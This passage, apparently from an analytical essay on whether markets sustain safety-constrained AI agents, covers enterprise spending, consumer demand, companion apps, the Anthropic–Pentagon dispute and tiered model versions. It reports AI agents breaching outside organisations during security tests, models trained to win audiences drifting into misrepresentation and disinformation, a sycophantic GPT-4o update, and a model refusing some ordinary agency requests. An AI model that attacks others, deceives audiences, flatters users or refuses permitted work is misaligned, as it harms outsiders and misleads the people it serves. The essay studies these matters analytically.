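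Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway that also measures spending. In August, open-weight models processed 56 per cent of its tokens but accounted for only 14 per cent of spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. An open-weight token therefore cost, on average, about an eighth as much as a closed one. Levene's model measures segment sizes as shares of spending, and by that measure closed models still held 86 per cent.

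Companies that explain why they switched models mostly cite price. Databricks tested models on its own code and found the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 statistically tied with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at $1.28 per task compared with $1.94. It decided to make GLM 5.2 an everyday model for its programmers. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending after moving to Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*.

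The lowest prices probably matter most on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that over five million developers use it, a much wider group than the buyers in large companies. OpenRouter's analysis of September 2026 found that 69 per cent of tokens went to Chinese laboratories. Like the other token counts, this overstates the share of spending that went to cheap models. It also does not measure the use of unconstrained agents, since Chinese models have their own limits, for instance on political topics.

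Better evidence of corporate caution comes from a developer survey by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the research company SlashData. According to *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), on the Japanese technology site @IT, the survey measured the share of development teams that got their AI features into live use. Among teams with closed models, the share rises from 54 per cent in small companies to 73 per cent in large ones. Among teams with open models, it rises only from 53 to 57 per cent. Business Standard's less detailed *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports the large-company figures as adoption rates.

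Mozilla attributes this to operating tools and trust rather than the models' ability. Large companies may well be paying for a supplier that handles security and takes the blame. But poor performance was the complaint that most distinguished developers who had given up on open models from those who stayed, so ability probably matters too. Wanting a reliable supplier is also different from wanting an agent that refuses profitable actions.

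Much of this spending may not involve autonomous agents. Ramp's economists reasoned that agents working by themselves would keep going at weekends. But Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If employees still start and supervise most AI work, companies have had little reason yet to pay for limits on what an agent does unsupervised.

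### Purchases after the 2026 break-ins

Security incidents involving AI agents gave companies a reason to reconsider their suppliers in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a July attack that OpenAI's agents probably carried out during a security evaluation. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

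The earlier Ramp figures below come from Ramp's July update, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The earlier Vercel figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers June.

| Measure | Before the disclosures | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses on Ramp paying Anthropic | 42.4% (July update) | 44.8% (October) |
| Businesses on Ramp paying OpenAI | 39.5% (July update) | 40.6% (October) |
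| Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway | 61% (June) | 64% (August) |
| Open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway | 29% (June) | 56% (August) |
| Open-weight share of spending on Vercel's gateway | under 4% (June) | 14% (August) |

Neither developer lost ground on Ramp. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached Vercel's gateway in early September at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and two days later it accounted for a third of spending there on OpenAI's models. Companies that feared OpenAI's agents would have been unlikely to buy the newest one so quickly.

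The growth of open-weight models is harder to interpret. It could include companies leaving the two developers in the news, but the shift began earlier. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens at about 11 per cent in April, so it had already more than doubled by June. That month, an American export order also barred Anthropic from offering Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone without notice, according to @IT. A company that worries about losing its supplier overnight has a good reason to run a model on its own machines, regardless of its views on agents that break into computers.

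Token spending on Ramp jumped 42 per cent in July but grew only 1.5 per cent across August and September, and spending on Anthropic fell 13 per cent in September, according to Freedom Bunker. The volume of tokens kept rising, so companies were paying less per token. On Vercel's gateway, nine in ten teams that used Claude Fable 5 cut back in August. More of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5 than to any other model, and it cost about half as much.

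These figures don't prove that companies are indifferent to safety. The break-ins happened during the developers' own tests and harmed outsiders, so no customer had to explain why its agent had attacked somebody. Both leading developers had incidents, so a worried buyer had no obvious safer choice between them. Spending by a few large customers could also easily hide a hundred nervous insurance companies changing supplier.

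Spending on customer support, where an AI's mistakes reach the public, gives a small sign of how companies weigh the risk. According to Ramp, customer support teams accounted for 0.8 per cent of classified AI spending in June and 13.3 per cent in October, possibly because companies were setting up chatbots. This use grew fastest in the months when the break-ins were in the news. Ramp expects such teams to choose cheap, fast models over the most capable ones. An honest debt-collection agent would be competing for similar budgets, where a low price may matter more than a reputation for restraint.

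## Consumer segments as a niche

Companies have little reason to pay for a constraint that protects outsiders. Individuals sometimes pay for such protections, as sales of free-range eggs and fair-trade coffee show. If enough people chose AI agents in the same way, constrained agents could have a niche that didn't depend on regulators or insurers.

### What people pay to spare a stranger

In 2015 the economists Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao published an experiment on whether concern for others survives in a market. Participants acted as firms, consumers or bystanders. Firms could make a cheap product that took money from a bystander each time it was bought, or a more expensive one that did no harm. Among Swiss participants, roughly 45 per cent of purchases were of the harmless product, which sold at a higher price. That share stayed fairly stable when more firms competed or when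 consumers had less information. In China the share was about 16 per cent, although participants there showed as much concern for others outside the market as the Swiss did. In both countries, people were less considerate as consumers than when they made a similar choice alone.

Richer consumers may buy more responsibly. Bartling, Valero and Weber varied consumers' incomes in a laboratory market and found that the share of responsible purchases rose with income.

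A segment with 45 per cent of spending would be larger than the regulated one in the worked example of Levene's model. But responsible buying was easy in the laboratory, because the harm was certain and consumers could learn which product caused it. Suppose somebody sells a used car through an AI agent. A constrained agent tells buyers about a faulty gearbox, and an unconstrained one does not. The seller gets more money from the unconstrained agent and may never learn why.

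### Does competition erode ethics?

Developers might want to sell the honest car agent but feel they can't afford to, since a rival would take the customers anyway. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, call this the "replacement logic" and argue that it is often wrong. In their model, each supplier chooses a price and how ethically to behave, and cares about both its profit and the harm its sales do.

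Suppose that hiding faults is worth an average of $30 per sale to the customer, so the honest agent's developer has to charge $30 less to attract the same customers. The developer would pay $40 per sale to avoid deceiving a buyer. It therefore prefers to sell the honest agent at a discount, whether it has two rivals or two hundred. Stronger competition makes customers more likely to leave over the $30, but it also lowers profit margins, so each lost customer matters less. Dewatripont and Tirole show that the two effects cancel. The supplier's choice of conduct, a, satisfies

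αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

where W is the good done per sale, α is how much the supplier cares about it, c is the cost per sale, φ is the discount that customers demand, and the primes mean "the change from slightly more ethical conduct". The number of rivals doesn't appear in the equation.

The result holds only if the supplier's concern and the cost of behaving well grow in proportion to sales, and if prices are free to move. When prices are fixed, more competition makes suppliers behave worse if customers prefer unethical conduct and better if they prefer ethical conduct. Many consumer AI apps are already free, so their developers can't easily lower prices.

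Competition can also push an honest developer into losses. If margins before the $30 discount are $100, the developer still earns $70 per sale. If rivals drive them down to $20, it loses $10 per sale. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that highly ethical suppliers and non-profits may then have to imitate less ethical rivals, and may need protection from competition. Even above break-even, a developer that earns $30 less on each sale has less to spend on its next model, so competition may shrink its market share without changing its conduct.

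Customers in this model can see how each supplier behaves. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assume instead that they see only the average conduct of the whole industry. If there are n firms, a firm that behaves better raises the average by only 1/n of its improvement, but it pays the full cost. In their example, conduct satisfies

a − φ̂/n = α / (1 + a)

where φ̂ is how much customers value ethical conduct. If φ̂ is 1 and α is 0.5, a monopolist chooses a = 1.22. With two firms, a is 0.78, with five it is 0.53, and with a very large number it is 0.37, the level the firms' own consciences support. When customers prefer unethical conduct, the effect reverses, and more competition improves behaviour because no single firm gets the credit for being unscrupulous.

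Consumer markets seem to put safety-constrained agents at a disadvantage. Users discover within minutes that an agent refuses a request, so developers of permissive agents get full credit for being permissive. It is much harder for users to see whether an agent treats strangers honestly, so developers of honest agents share the credit for honesty with other developers.

### Users who check

Consumers could learn which developers to trust from journalists or from their own experience. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models learning from journalists. Developers earn 0.4 when a user adopts their product, and making it safe costs them extra. Users gain 0.4 from a safe product and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a careless news outlet that is right half the time, or pay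 for a careful one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Developers and users gradually switch to whichever strategies earn more.

Safe development survived when safety cost developers less than about 0.25 and the careful outlet cost users less than about 0.35. A safe developer sells to 90 per cent of the careful outlet's followers and an unsafe one to 10 per cent, so each follower is worth 0.32 more to the safe developer. All other users treat the two kinds of developer alike. If safety costs 0.1, safe development is therefore more profitable only when at least 31 per cent of users follow the careful outlet. If it costs 0.2, the share must be at least 63 per cent.

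The number of followers then rises and falls. When most developers are safe, users save money by adopting everything without checking, which lets unsafe developers spread until the news is worth paying for again. This stabilizing mechanism can break down. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6 per cent ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. A safe developer can't recover from that state because it has no customers, but the population did escape in simulations where users and developers occasionally switched strategy at random.

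*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and can pay to check what they are getting. A state in which every user adopts and every developer is safe is stable only if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of making AI safe, because developers compare only those two amounts once users stop checking.

User checks can partly make up for weak penalties. In the main example, adoption is worth 4 to each side, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1. A user who checks leaves after the first bad experience, so an unsafe developer sells to that user only once in ten rounds. Being safe is then more profitable if about 11 per cent of users check and the rest adopt blindly. When checking cost little, every developer in the simulation became safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, developers swung between safe and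 unsafe, and at a cost of 1 they became unsafe and users gave up on AI. When simulated users learned by trial and error, safety disappeared only when a check cost about 2, half the benefit of adoption.

The few users who check whether agents are safe protect everyone else, but the burden of checking falls on them, so each has a reason to stop. A penalty above the cost of safety removes that problem, but then the regulator, rather than consumers, is keeping constrained agents in business.

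Both models also assume that unsafe AI hurts the person who uses it. Bashir and colleagues find that if users still benefit from it on balance and penalties are weak, there is a stable outcome in which everybody adopts unsafe AI. The agent that hides the faulty gearbox fits this case, since its customer got a good price and has no reason to leave.

### What wins an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, voters and social media users, and measured how honest the models remained. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates or posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose the message they preferred from each pair. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in a second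 version, also on the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

The table shows results for the second version. The third column shows how often the trained model beat the untrained model, so 50 per cent means no improvement. The last two columns show the share of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

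| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Disinformation on social media nearly tripled for Qwen but fell for Llama. With populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also counted, the models got worse in nine of ten comparisons. Real people also tended to prefer the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's 520 times out of 925.

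The training taught the models to please an audience that couldn't check their claims. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. In a real market, some customers would complain or leave bad reviews, as the users in *Trust or Check?* do when they stop buying.

The experiment is weaker evidence that honest agents would lose. Only 2.6 per cent of the trained Llama model's sales pitches contained a misrepresentation. Even if all of those had won, replacing them with honest pitches that win half the time would reduce the model's success rate only from 55.9 to about 54.6 per cent. If sales grow in proportion to contests won, an agent with a filter against false claims would have a w of at least 0.98. In a uniform market it would still lose eventually, but it would take about 200 periods to fall from half the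 market to 1 per cent. The disadvantage could be larger if much of the model's persuasiveness came from exaggerations that GPT-4o didn't flag, such as a vague promise of "high-quality materials".

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people and encourage poor decisions, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and that the people who tried it before release seemed to like it.

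### Companions and adult content

The hardest consumer market for constrained agents is AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, a lover or a fictional character. A constrained companion might refuse sexual role-play, remind users that it is software or discourage them from talking to it all night. These limits remove the reason many people use companions.

Replika was one of the first popular companion apps. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app didn't check ages. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for everyone. Many users were distraught, and in March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

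Larger developers have since had to decide how far to enter this market.

| Developer | What it did | Main pressure for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Launched a flirtatious companion called Ani in July 2025; in January 2026 stopped its chatbot Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes | An investigation by the British regulator Ofcom; Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok |
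| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 | Parents' lawsuits and questions from regulators |
| Meta | Announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters | Press reports and demands for parental controls |
| OpenAI | Announced erotica for verified adults in October 2025; had shelved it indefinitely by March 2026, according to the *Financial Times* | Objections from staff and investors |
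| Microsoft | Ruled out erotica in October 2025 | The company's own policy |

The last column does not include customers asking for a more restrained product. Character.AI acted after several families had sued it, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with one of its characters. The company said it had also seen news reports and received questions from regulators about how open-ended chat affects teenagers. By its own account, under-18s were less than a tenth of its users, so it gave up few users to reduce a large legal risk.

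Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that other companies would build erotic chatbots, but he still declined to enter the business. Microsoft can easily afford that choice because it earns most of its money elsewhere. OpenAI's position was less steady. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the lack of a "sex bot" in ChatGPT as an example of growth the company had turned down. Two months later he announced the plan for erotica, on the principle that adults should be treated as adults.

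Users whom these companies turn away have other options. Aubakirova and Midha found that role-play accounted for about half of open-weight models' token use on OpenRouter. Much of this is ordinary gaming and storytelling, but the share suggests that permissive agents have a solid niche. Mainstream assistants that refuse explicit content and companions that specialise in it coexist for now because they serve different people.

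Payment processors and app stores also limit the permissive side of the market. Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, lost its card payment processor in May 2025 because it wouldn't remove legal adult content. A developer that depends on card payments or Apple's app store has a reason to restrict explicit material even if all its users want it.

### Who wants the constraint?

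Some adults want limits on their own use. A person might prefer a companion that ends the conversation at midnight, but the same person may open a more permissive app an hour later. Dewatripont and Tirole count such present-biased buyers among those whose demand rewards unethical suppliers, even though these buyers are the ones harmed. How people pay probably matters, because someone who buys a year's subscription chooses in a calm moment instead of deciding again every night, as someone who pays per message does. Developers that measure success by time spent in the app will see only the nightly choices, so they may conclude that nobody wants the limit.

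Parents want constraints on the AI their children use, and they often pay the bills. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. The controls let a parent set quiet hours and reduce sensitive content on a linked account. But the teenager must accept the link and can later remove it, although the parent is then notified. Parents can therefore create demand for constrained agents only as far as they control what their children use. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families, 72 per cent of teenagers said they had used an AI companion, and about half used one regularly. Many of these apps are free, so a child doesn't need a parent's money to switch.

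Governments can constrain children's agents without relying on parents. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to take measures against showing minors sexually explicit images, and to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. Australia's online safety codes have required age checks for sexually explicit chatbots since March 2026. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement.

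In Levene's model, a segment with a tenth of all spending can keep constrained agents in business by itself only if w in that segment is above 10. As with the regulated lenders, a w that high would probably require an enforced ban. A ban for minors would also need age checks that work.

However, developers can respond to such rules by leaving the market. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended companions to teenagers instead of building a safer version, and moved teenagers to other features, such as making videos and stories. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Such a law may protect children better than any constrained companion would, but it would leave constrained companions no market among minors.

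## Buyers who reject constraints: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The buyers discussed so far either value a constraint or don't care about it, but some object to it. The American military is a well-documented example. In March 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its systems after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on their use.

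### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

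Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

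In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every limit and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to all suppliers by ordering that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

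The constraint was therefore already shrinking before anyone banned it, presumably because Anthropic wanted to keep the customer.

### What each side argued

The department's main argument was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. The department also pointed to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals. Later, while talking to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic told the department before the ban that it had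 no objection to the operation.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the department in court, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to follow the law would not protect people enough. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

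A developer is well placed to judge what its model can do reliably, so the argument about weapons is partly a technical warning. The argument about surveillance is a political judgment, and it is less clear that a supplier should be the one to make it. The department fears losing a tool in the middle of an operation. That would be a strong reason to avoid a supplier that could switch the tool off, but it is a much weaker reason to reject a contract term that the supplier can't enforce.

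### The ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

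Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

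### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
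| Did Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Due before the ban | Enough to give it afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin held that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, which doesn't include openly insisting on contract terms. The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the department has installed it, so the department dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

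Lin also found that the department had broken the law's procedures, for instance by not telling Congress which milder measures it had considered. On free speech, she relied on the timing and wording of the announcements. The same limits had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude, and it punished Anthropic a day after Amodei's public refusal. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this email was hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a saboteur.

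Her ruling leaves the department free to choose any AI supplier, so it does not have to buy Claude. She wrote that it acted unlawfully by going further and punishing Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. The majority held that this counts as manipulating the product, according to the National Law Review. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on the other law, whose wording suggests hostile intent.

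The disagreement about free speech is more direct. The majority concluded that the dispute was about a contract, because Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without retaliation and the department had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. Lin had used the continued negotiations as evidence that the department didn't really consider Anthropic a danger. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Katsas's view that the President and the Secretary of War must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

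Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it in the law do. Otherwise, she warned, the government could call any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. A National Law Review article raises a similar worry that the majority's reading could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay.

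The two courts also focused on different constraints. Lin concentrated on the contract, which Anthropic couldn't enforce technically, while the D.C. Circuit majority relied on limits that Anthropic trains into the model. If the majority's reading stands, developers that build limits into their models run a greater legal risk than those that only write them down. That is a problem for safety, because trained limits work even when nobody is checking how the customer behaves. And because nearly every commercial model refuses something, the law could apply to almost any supplier, leaving the department largely free to choose whom to exclude.

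The dispute is still in the courts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against government contractors in general, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. An appeal to the Supreme Court would normally wait for the full court's decision. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic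 blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling too. The 4 March email is the closest the two sides seem to have come to a settlement.

### Who took the work

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included both principles Anthropic had fought for, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The contract excerpts OpenAI published allow use for all lawful purposes but bar the models from directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work earlier the same week.

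OpenAI argued that its own technical safeguards, which it would keep running in the cloud, protected these limits better than contract terms alone. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that the press later obtained.

OpenAI's agent resembles the compromise in Levene's model, the debt-collection agent that hints at a lawsuit without threatening one. The compromise does well if a buyer accepts a small constraint as readily as none, as the department apparently did. A buyer gives up very little by accepting a limit that forbids only what law and policy already forbid, and the limit can disappear when the policy changes. How much OpenAI's limits restrain the department depends on the contract terms that go beyond existing rules, and on whether outsiders can tell if the department breaks them.

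### What a ban does to w

Once the department has removed Claude, agents with Anthropic's limits have a w of 0 in its segment. A better model would not help, because the department already thought highly of Claude and Anthropic's government customers had praised its performance. The alignment tax here came entirely from the refusal to drop the limits. Cheaper or more capable constrained agents can win over a lender who cares about collections, but not a buyer who objects to the constraint.

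This is the reverse of a regulator shutting unconstrained agents out of a sector. In Levene's model, a segment with w = 0 guarantees unconstrained agents at least that segment's share of the market, however badly they do elsewhere. It also makes it harder for constrained agents to survive. In the worked example, w averaged 1.02 across the market. Suppose a buyer with 1 per cent of all spending, previously in the open segment where w is 0.9, bans constrained agents. The average falls to 1.011, and they survive. If the ban also covers contractors with another 2 per cent of spending, the average falls to 0.993, and constrained agents eventually disappear from the whole market. This happens once the ban covers more than about 2.2 per cent of spending.

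A ban's reach can therefore matter more than the buyer's own spending. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much, mostly through lost business with contractors and other customers. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over the losses, but the government offered no evidence against the figure.

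The ban Hegseth announced on 27 February would have extended far beyond the military's own purchases. Amazon and Google both work for the military, sell access to Claude and supply Anthropic with computing power. Read literally, the announcement would have forced them to choose between the military and Anthropic. One buyer could then have set w close to 0 in segments where it buys nothing. Lin blocked this part of the order in March, and the department later conceded that no law allowed it.

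The surviving ban is narrower, but its limits are unclear. It covers contractors' use of Anthropic's products in their work for the department, and it doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note on the law firm Wiley's site, reports that the Justice Department assured Lin that the designation she was reviewing left contractors free to use Claude for other customers. Contracts under the 2018 law forbid using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". An article in the National Law Review discusses whether that includes accounting software with Claude inside it, and predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. A company that runs the same software for all its customers may find it easier to give up Claude everywhere than to prove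 that no military project uses it.

Some customers reacted before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its Food and Drug Administration work, which has nothing to do with weapons.

### Why Anthropic kept growing

Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew in 2026, and in April the company overtook OpenAI among the businesses that Ramp tracks. The D.C. Circuit majority mentioned reports that Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Supporters of separate markets could cite this as evidence that a constrained developer can lose a hostile buyer and prosper elsewhere.

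Anthropic's growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Lin gave it little weight because most of it came after her preliminary injunction of 26 March had suspended the broadest measures. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it in April, so the growth does show that Anthropic could withstand the narrower ban. Nobody has observed how the company would have done under the boycott that Hegseth first announced. The growth also doesn't show that customers were paying for the two limits, which few businesses would ever run into.

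The government's behaviour suggests that w was not quite 0 even in this segment. Lin cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities. The White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on the model at about the same time. A buyer may make exceptions to its own ban when the excluded supplier has something nobody else offers, but those exceptions last only as long as the supplier's lead.

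The dispute may have a larger effect on developers that have not yet chosen their limits. Lin described the government's actions as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller company without Anthropic's commercial revenue could lose most of its sales if it insisted on the same two limits, so it might not ask for them. Court records and lists of excluded suppliers would not include such a company.

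## Developers that sell both kinds of agent

In Levene's model, constrained and unconstrained agents are rival types, as if each had its own developer. But a company that sells honest debt-collection agents to regulated lenders could sell a bluffing version to everyone else. The largest AI developers already do something similar, offering the same AI model with different limits to different buyers. If one company sells both kinds of agent, neither kind has to drive the other out of the market.

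### One organism, several forms

Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of organisms with the same genes to develop differently in different conditions. Some water fleas grow helmets or spines only when they detect chemicals from predators in the water. This protects them where there are predators and saves resources elsewhere.

In theory, plastic organisms do better than specialists when conditions vary, the organism has a reliable signal of the conditions it will face, flexibility itself barely reduces fitness, and the organism can produce each form nearly as well as a specialist would. A water flea in a pond that always has predators gains nothing from being able to grow a helmet on demand.

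In the worked example of Levene's model, where regulated lenders make up 30 per cent of spending, constrained agents settle at two thirds of the market. If a new developer sells each lender whichever agent suits it, the developer's w relative to the unconstrained agent is 1.3 among regulated lenders and 1 elsewhere. The test applied to the agent that hints at lawsuits gives a total of 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.075, so the developer spreads. It still spreads if maintaining two versions lowers its growth factor by up to about 7 per cent, and within that limit neither specialist can return once the developer has taken over.

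Before the takeover, with two specialists, constrained agents hold most of both segments. Afterwards, the plastic developer sells only honest agents to regulated lenders and only bluffing agents to everyone else. Only the regulated lenders' borrowers then deal with an honest agent, and the constrained share of the whole market falls from 67 to 30 per cent. However, the honest agent's survival no longer depends on the average of w. If w in the open segment fell to 0.85, separate constrained developers would disappear, but the plastic developer would keep selling the honest agent to regulated lenders.

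### Versions of Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is for everyone and has extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. If a Fable user asks for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), classifiers that screen requests pass the task to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models.

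Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted organisations and individuals. Life scientists can apply through a verification programme that relaxes only the biology safeguards, and security teams can apply through a separate one. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access. Anthropic also built Mythos 5.1 into Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use the model this way without qualifying for direct access to Mythos.

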